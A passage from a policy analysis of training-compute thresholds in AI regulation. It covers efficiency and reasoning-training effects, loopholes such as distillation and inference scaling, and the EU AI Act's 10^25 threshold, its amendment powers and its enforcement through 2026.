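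Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the link between compute and risk was changing too quickly to support any fixed threshold. Hooker, who then headed the research arm of the AI company Cohere, noted that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Cleaner data and better training methods had made up for the smaller size, and Hooker expected that a new model design could make any existing threshold irrelevant.

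These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they use parameter counts. Training a small model on a lot of text can take as many operations as training a large model on a little. Hooker's other examples concern compute directly. If two developers train models with the same number of operations and only one adds safety training, a compute threshold treats both models alike. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not seem any riskier than its predecessors.

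Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, which serve as a filter and need not measure danger precisely. A filter still has to catch the models that matter, however. Heim and Koessler expected the link between training compute and capability to weaken gradually, and they expected that improvements made after pre-training would not let a model "leapfrog" others that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. In September 2024, within months of both papers, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, which tested those expectations.

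### Two opposite corrections

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already warned that even steady progress creates a problem for a fixed threshold. Suppose a threshold of *T* operations is appropriate when a legislature sets it. If algorithmic efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, the same capability needs only *T*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. But the largest training runs are also growing, and if they grow *s*-fold a year, a threshold meant to keep pace with them has to rise to *T* × *s*^*t* over the same period.

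Suppose efficiency improves 6-fold a year (*g* = 6) and the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year (*s* = 4.5), both within the range of recent estimates. Over two years, efficiency improves 36-fold, so a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 to keep covering models with the same capability. The largest runs grow about 20-fold, so the threshold would have to rise to about 2 × 10^27 to keep covering only frontier models. These two thresholds differ by a factor of about 730, and that factor grows 27-fold each year.

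How to correct a compute threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. If legislators are worried about a known ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If they want to examine the newest and least understood models, it should rise with the compute used to train frontier models. A single fixed number therefore can't serve both purposes for long. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 initially suited the second purpose, since no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024.

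A threshold lowered to track a given capability would soon cover many start-ups and university groups, a drawback the formula leaves out. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the computing needed for a capability from $70 million to about $1 million in two years. They also treat the efficiency rate as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, since society may get better at coping with a given capability.

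Both *g* and *s* are estimates, though the growth of the largest runs is better established, at least for the past. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in these runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, they would be roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated four- to fivefold annual growth for pre-training in a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff.

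That growth may not continue. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) relays reports from inside the leading companies that pre-training well beyond the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had brought only modest gains, possibly because good training text was running out. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models from that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If the largest runs stopped growing, their growth would no longer be a reason to raise a threshold, but the reason to lower it would remain.

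### The dispute over efficiency

Estimates of *g* vary far more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. Few models take all the same tests, so they fitted a statistical model that placed every AI model and every test on one scale of capability and difficulty. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and the quality of its algorithms *b*:

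*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

The constant *k* is the gain in capability from adding compute while the method stays the same. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differed in size but shared a training recipe. Their average estimate was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The ln(*F*) needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, a year, which means the compute needed falls roughly sixfold.

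This central figure depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama families give improvements of fivefold and fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives twentyfold. The full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

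Earlier estimates were lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several, including one based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, an improvement of about 2.7-fold a year. Another estimate, based on the falling price of using open-weight models, is about 3.2-fold a year after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. It measures the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

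Measuring catch-up directly gives a much higher estimate. This method takes a fixed score and finds, at each date, the model that reached it with the least training compute. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the required compute fell roughly 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how results are averaged across scores. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model's release, with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

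For each estimate, the table shows how far a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall in two years to keep covering models with the same capability.

| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Price of running open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 9.6 × 10^24 |
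| Models at the frontier of capability (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Models with the best algorithms (Ho and colleagues) | 9-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Catch-up to a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 to 2.8 × 10^22 |

The catch-up figures probably overstate how fast training algorithms improve. A single model trained with unusually little compute can set the trend for a given score, and the yearly rates for individual scores ran from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. The newer models include reasoning models that use a lot of compute when they answer, which the method doesn't count. Later models can also learn from existing ones, which is why Ho and colleagues excluded models that had done so from their data. But a company that wants to reproduce a dangerous ability with little compute will use whatever help existing models can give. A rule concerned with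 the spread of that ability therefore needs a catch-up rate that includes this help, even if nobody can yet measure it well.

Training efficiency may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gain over about a decade to two changes. At the amount of compute typical of 2023, the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer design that most language models now use improved efficiency about 352-fold. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from added about 3.7-fold. Other improvements that helped equally at all scales added only 2.6-fold in total. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the rate for large models can differ greatly from the rate for small ones, and future progress depends on whether someone finds another change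 of that size. A statute that cut its threshold by a fixed percentage each year would therefore rely on a steady rate of progress that the history does not show.

All these estimates also share the weaknesses of the tests they are based on. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of a fixed size, as the Celsius scale does. This is a problem for Ho and colleagues' formula, which treats equal steps on the scale as equal gains in capability. The catch-up method only requires judging whether two models are equally capable, but models with the same score on science questions may still differ in how much they could help someone planning an attack.

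### Reasoning training

Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's 2025 article argues that regular updates would keep a compute threshold useful if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, but that updates are no longer enough. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute. Newer methods produce far more capability from each operation, or use operations that the usual totals leave out.

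Reasoning training is a form of post-training in which the developer gives the model difficult problems, often in mathematics or programming, and uses reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. The model learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built from GPT-4o. At its highest reasoning setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o 50%. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

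OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so the comparison relies on Epoch AI's best guesses. Part of the gain also came from running o1 for longer on each question. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence about training. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth of the compute used for pre-training.

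Even if a law counts the operations used in reasoning training, a model may improve a lot without crossing the threshold. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds a tenth as many for reasoning, the total is 9.9 × 10^25, still below 10^26, though the model may have improved as much as it would have with several times the pre-training. Reasoning training could also become too large to leave out of the count. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for it was increasing tenfold every three to five months. That pace cannot last once reasoning runs are as large as the biggest pre-training runs, but by then a law that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler advised, would leave out much of the training compute.

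Broader measures of capability also suggest that progress sped up fairly suddenly. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. April 2024 was before o1's release, so reasoning training may not explain all of the acceleration. Still, every model that raised the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

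Heim and Koessler's expectation about leapfrogging was only partly right. In the ranking by Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, at its high setting, scored slightly above GPT-4.5, which the company had introduced as its largest model. Developers can add reasoning training to large models too, and more pre-training compute should then give an advantage again. But the smaller model keeps its new abilities, and a fixed compute threshold meant to cover models with those abilities still won't cover it.

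### Operations missing from the total

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than the correct word alone. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. This saving was possible only because Google had already trained BERT. A full account would include the compute used to train the student, train the teacher and run the teacher to produce the examples, but Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the student's training.

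Large companies now routinely distil models, because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta trained the small and medium versions of Llama 4 using a much larger model called Behemoth. If a law counts only the operations used to train the smaller model, a company's most widely used models could fall below the threshold while having much of the ability of a model above it.

Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, creates a similar gap. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Executive Order 14110, unlike the EU's AI Act, did not count such compute. Even a broad definition can miss some of the work that models do to prepare training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used models to build whole practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to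 select, filter and expand existing data.

The usual compute total for a finished model also leaves out the compute used to build reward models, the separate models that judge its answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may generate millions of answers to train reward models, and their quality largely determines what the finished model learns. OpenAI's researchers credited a strong "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

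### Capability added after training

Some gains in capability require no further training. Giving a model a web browser or a programming environment can improve its results considerably, as Epoch AI found when it compared OpenAI's o3 with and without tools. Anthropic's Claude Code surrounds a general model with software that makes it much better at programming. Two companies can therefore use the same model, with the same training compute, to offer products that differ greatly in what they can do.

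A developer or user can also let the model do more work on each request, such as writing a longer chain of reasoning or trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ord draws on earlier research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute often improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute.

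By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10^27. The extra inference takes its equivalent training compute from well below every AI threshold to well above them. The range in the earlier research gives results from 10^26 to 10^28, so the conversion is very rough. At the 0.7 rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations would need only about 27 times the usual inference compute to match one trained with 10^26.

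Ord describes several limits to what extra inference compute can do. Many techniques stop improving results beyond a certain amount of compute, although OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference helps most with problems that reward long, methodical work, such as mathematics and programming, and less with tasks that depend on quick judgment. It also means fewer copies can run at once. If each task takes a hundred times the compute, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. This makes a sudden large increase in the number of powerful systems less likely, but it does little to reduce the danger where one success is enough, as in designing a weapon.

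Companies can also use inference during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. A network suggested promising moves, a search explored thousands of continuations, and DeepMind trained the network to predict what the search had found. Repeating this cycle brought the network to about the level of a human professional, even without search. If language-model developers do the same on a large scale, a sufficiently broad count of training operations would include that inference. But outsiders may know little about what the resulting model can do until the developers release it.

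### Repairs to the number and the measure

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) sorts the methods that could let a capable model stay below a threshold into four categories: fine-tuning, reuse of existing models (including distillation), expansion of a trained model with new parameters, and heavy inference. It proposes a fix for each.

They would count fine-tuning operations only when these exceed 15% of the original training compute, because otherwise millions of people and small firms could face paperwork for minor adjustments. They derived the figure from a scaling law, under which about 14.4% more compute reduces a model's loss by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that a test can reliably detect. But loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to what reinforcement learning adds when it is used to train reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that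 o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the original compute, so the 15% rule would have ignored one of the largest jumps in capability of recent years.

For reused and expanded models, Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the threshold according to how much compute the method typically saves. Alternatively, a student would take on its teacher's duties whenever the teacher was above the threshold, even if the company had not released the teacher. This second option seems more durable because it depends on the model's history rather than on an estimate of savings. It would work less well when the student's developer does not own the teacher and cannot find out how much compute went into it.

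One proposal would convert any inference above a normal level into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. Ord objects to this kind of approach because current thresholds regulate a model, whereas inference depends on how someone uses it. The same model might be above the threshold in a research laboratory and below it in a customer-service chatbot, and its status could change from one day to the next. He suggests a two-level threshold instead, which would cover every model above 10^26 operations, and models above a lower figure, perhaps 10^24, if they have had the post-training needed to benefit from heavy inference. An official could apply this before release but would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify, and Ord concedes that the line would be less clear. By 2026 almost every leading model would probably have met the post-training condition, so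 the lower figure would be the real threshold.

Legislators can change the threshold to correct for steady gains in pre-training efficiency or for growth at the frontier, but they must first decide which of the two to follow. Hooker proposes automating the second correction by setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year. The threshold would then change without a vote, but a model could drop out of oversight simply because others had overtaken it.

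Regulators need to redefine training compute to account for the operations spent on teacher models, synthetic data and reward models. Lowering the threshold instead would catch some models that benefit from this uncounted compute, but it would also catch models that don't, because the uncounted share varies between models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, also calls for clearer counting rules. Developers would still need to keep records of work spread over several models and sometimes several companies.

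Reasoning training, tools and inference require a different measure, because the number of operations no longer indicates how much capability they add. One candidate is effective compute, the amount of training compute that older algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler think it could one day be for AI what GDP per head is for economics, but they advise regulators against using it for now. Researchers disagree about which test to base it on, nobody can calculate it reliably until the model exists, and checking it could expose a company's trade secrets. Hooker would combine several measures of performance into a risk index, but that also can't be calculated reliably until the model exists.

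None of these measures replaces compute as an early warning. *Beyond Training* still treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen, and the 2025 article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind predicts that the most capable models will keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. The article suggests adding direct tests of what models can do, or regulating the organisation as a whole, so that officials don't have to decide which operations belong to which model. Officials can still use Heim and Koessler's filter to decide where to look first, but falling below the threshold is no longer good evidence that a model is safe to ignore.

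## The EU's 10^25 threshold and the power to change it

The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommend. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable. The developer can dispute this, and officials can add models below the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the number without a new law. Negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, and it still applied three years later.

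### From intended uses to general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act sorted AI systems by risk, based mainly on their intended use, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. For limited risks it mostly required openness, so that people would know when they were talking to a machine. It had no rules for models without a particular use.

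Intended use is a sensible trigger for a program that ranks job applications, but a poor one for a large language model. The same model can rank applications, write software and answer medical questions, often for customers the developer has never met. Under the draft, most duties would have fallen on the company that put the model to a high-risk use, although only the original developer knew what data the model had been trained on.

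The Act's original trigger became inadequate before the Act was law, and national governments noticed the problem before most of the public had heard of general-purpose AI models. The Council, which represents those governments, included some provisions on general-purpose AI in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the details to the Commission. The chatbot's popularity made the gap a political issue, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of such models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules, partly to protect European start-ups. The compromise set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful, with 10^25 operations as the dividing line.

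### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act puts these duties on the "provider", the company that markets a model under its own name, whether it developed the model itself or had another company do so. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

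The underlying test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 treats compute as evidence of these capabilities. It presumes that a model has them when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, which shifts the burden of proof to the provider.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, the provider can argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument, and end when the Commission informs the provider that it agrees.

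This procedure corrects some over-inclusion as the technology advances. A language model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations by the methods of 2023 would have been close to the frontier that year and far behind it in 2026. Its provider could now make a good case for exemption, even though the threshold in the Act hasn't changed. But each case takes work to prepare and judge. In Kaplow's terms, the threshold is a rule and the rebuttal is a standard, and the work of applying the standard grows with the number of models that cross the threshold.

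### Designating models below the line

The threshold can miss models that used less compute but have capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can designate these models separately, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its benchmark results. The Commission can also consider how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use, neither of which a compute total measures. Another criterion is reach, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model.

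Parameter count is first on the list, and it also appears in a recital suggesting that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, should count as general-purpose. Parameter count would be a poor trigger by itself, because developers can compensate for having fewer parameters by training on more text. Some designs also use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word).

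V3 also shows why the power to designate matters. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 from V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several difficult tests. The extra reasoning training was much too small to take the total past 10^25. The compute presumption would therefore not have covered R1, even though it was among the largest models in the world by parameter count.

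The Commission designates models one at a time and has to justify each decision. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The article also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### What a delegated act can change

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could make a change necessary. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware can be a reason to raise it.

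The Act mostly resolves this conflict in favour of following the frontier. It defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models at the time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise explains that updates should ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". A model can therefore leave the category while remaining just as useful to an attacker, without anyone having to show that defences have improved.

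The Commission uses delegated acts to supplement or amend a law, under powers granted by that law. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this only for "non-essential elements". The Parliament and the Council must settle the essential elements themselves and define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power they delegate. In a 2012 case about the surveillance of sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice held that rules are essential if adopting them requires political choices that belong to the legislature.

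Article 51 clearly lets the Commission change 10^25 to another number or add a benchmark score as a further sign of high-impact capabilities. Article 52 separately lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII. It has no such power over the definition of high-impact capabilities or the main duties of providers. It also could not apply the chapter to whole companies instead of models, a change that Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's 2025 article suggests regulators might make. It is less clear whether the Commission could drop compute altogether. The text refers to amending thresholds and supplementing indicators, which suggests that new measures can be added alongside compute but may not replace it.

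Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the act or withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts. With the extension, the wait can be about as long as the original 180-day wait for American computer limits, but the Parliament and the Council's powers partly address the complaint that delegation leaves elected politicians with no say.

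The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether a change is necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that where a law is silent on timing, the Commission can choose when to adopt such measures. Similarly, before mid-1999 the Clinton administration could raise the computer limits but had no fixed schedule for doing so.

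### The 10^23 indicator

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. A small developer would find that hard to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) therefore added an indicator. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate either language or images or video from text.

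The Commission derived this figure from the billion parameters in the recital, judging 10^23 operations typical for a model of that size trained on a large amount of data. The six-operations approximation puts that amount at about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose compute over parameters because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number, although the guidelines call it "an imperfect proxy".

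The indicator allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. A model below 10^23 can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The indicator still covers many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number of models above 10^23 at 324 or more in May 2025.

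The Commission had proposed 10^22 when it consulted the public in April 2025. Some of its examples of billion-parameter models had used less than 10^23, but the Commission decided that these were unrepresentative because academics and non-profit groups had built them for research. Within three months, it raised the figure to 10^23. It could move this quickly because the guidelines are not binding. They describe how the Commission intends to apply the law, which only the Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively. This gives companies a more current number, but less certainty that a court would uphold it.

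### How to count the operations

The Act refers to "cumulative" compute but doesn't specify in detail what to count. The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts for advice. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the model a company deploys. Companies could exclude computation only if it met specified criteria. This definition covers both pre-training and reasoning training, but not the extra inference used when a customer runs the finished model.

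They describe two ways to estimate the total. One is the parameter-based method applied above to V3. The other is hardware-based and multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the average fraction of that speed achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million chip-hours for V3, or 10^10 chip-seconds. Each chip, an H800, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, the total is again about 3.3 × 10^24. If they averaged half, it is 5 × 10^24, and an outsider usually can't tell which fraction is right.

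Erben and colleagues discuss several checks on company figures, including comparing the results of the two methods, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters. Monitoring might also reveal training runs that a company had not declared. They suggest that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, so that officials know about a model before it exists.

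Counting rules go out of date too. Erben and colleagues write that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before the spread of reasoning models. Apart from DeepSeek, the companies building these models had published little about how they used compute, so much of the advice rests on limited data and informal conversations with company staff.

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This protects thousands of firms that make small adjustments. But the threshold is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, and even 15% was probably too high to cover o1's reasoning training. A company could therefore greatly improve another company's model by adding reasoning training, without taking on any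 of a provider's duties.

### How many models the threshold will catch

Only four notable models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations at the end of 2023, when negotiators agreed on the figure. To estimate how quickly the number of such models would grow, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from the total compute available for AI and works out how developers would divide it among models.

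They assumed that total compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. The rest would go to inference, experiments and other uses. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs.

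The table shows the median forecast for the cumulative number of models at the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The counts for 2020 to 2023 also fell within the method's 90% ranges, but this is a fairly easy test because data from those years was used to build the model. Several inputs are based on only about six yearly observations.

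The counts also differ from the number of models the EU would regulate. Some companies will never offer their models in Europe, and some image and video models may not count as general-purpose. However, the database includes only notable models, and the forecast leaves out companies that take on duties by modifying a model.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold defined relative to the frontier. Every three months, a regulator would identify the largest model so far and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast stayed between 14 and 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. These figures count new models each year, whereas the 165 is a running total. Counting only new models over the four years, the fixed threshold would cover about 142 and the relative one about 60.

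A relative threshold would make a regulator's workload easier to predict, but developers would know the threshold only three months ahead, and a large training run can take longer than that to plan and finish. One company's unusually large run could also release all its competitors from their duties. If somebody trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so they would have fallen below it.

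Epoch AI's early counts fit the forecast well. It had found 24 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. The reports of its later counts are less reliable. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributes a count of 12 notable models to Epoch AI in April 2026, while its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives more than 30 the following month. A running total cannot fall from 30 to 12, so the lower figure must be wrong or based on a different definition. If the true number in May 2026 was only slightly above 30, it was below Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. There may have been fewer large training runs than expected, or companies may just have stopped publishing enough detail for outsiders to estimate training compute.

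Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its less optimistic scenario and 80 in its more optimistic one. The projection of 30 is close to the 24 in the table, but the agreement is only limited evidence that either forecast is right, because both use Epoch AI's database and assume that compute will keep growing rapidly.

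### What the Commission has done with its power

Pressure to change the threshold began before the duties applied. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has often warned of the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

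In February 2026 the news service MLex obtained an internal note of the Commission's priorities for the year. According to LexisNexis, the priorities included a review of the compute threshold. The Commission had "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this ruled out action in 2026. If those criteria are the ones in Annex XIII, the Commission had put off the work most relevant to models like R1, which are very capable but below the compute threshold.

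Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged an update and tens of models would probably cross it within months.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of 2026 is right, there will be about two models above the threshold for each member of the unit.

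The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

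The exact threshold makes little difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they build some of the most advanced models by any measure. It matters more for smaller developers and for the Commission's workload. It also matters that compute is counted reliably. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

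By early December 2026 there was no sign of a delegated act changing the threshold, and no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below it. There are reasonable arguments for waiting. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would leave fewer models to supervise, but it would also remove the presumption from most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, unless the EU's broader counting rules put them back above it. The Commission would then have to designate the dangerous ones individually. Lowering the threshold would catch efficient models such as R1, but also many that are far from the frontier. A stable threshold also makes it easier for providers to plan. But a power to update the threshold helps only if officials use it or explain why they haven't. Erben and colleagues recommended regular reviews and a threshold aimed at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The fixed threshold probably covered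 more models than that before the end of 2024.

### Late standards and postponed duties

For the high-risk uses at the centre of the 2021 draft, the Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on two outside bodies, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards that explain how to meet them. Once the EU officially publishes a reference to a standard, a company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the law.

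The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the two organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The rest were still in development.

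Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. According to a document published by the Council of the EU, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the duties start once standards or other support tools were available, with a final deadline in case the standards never came. The Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

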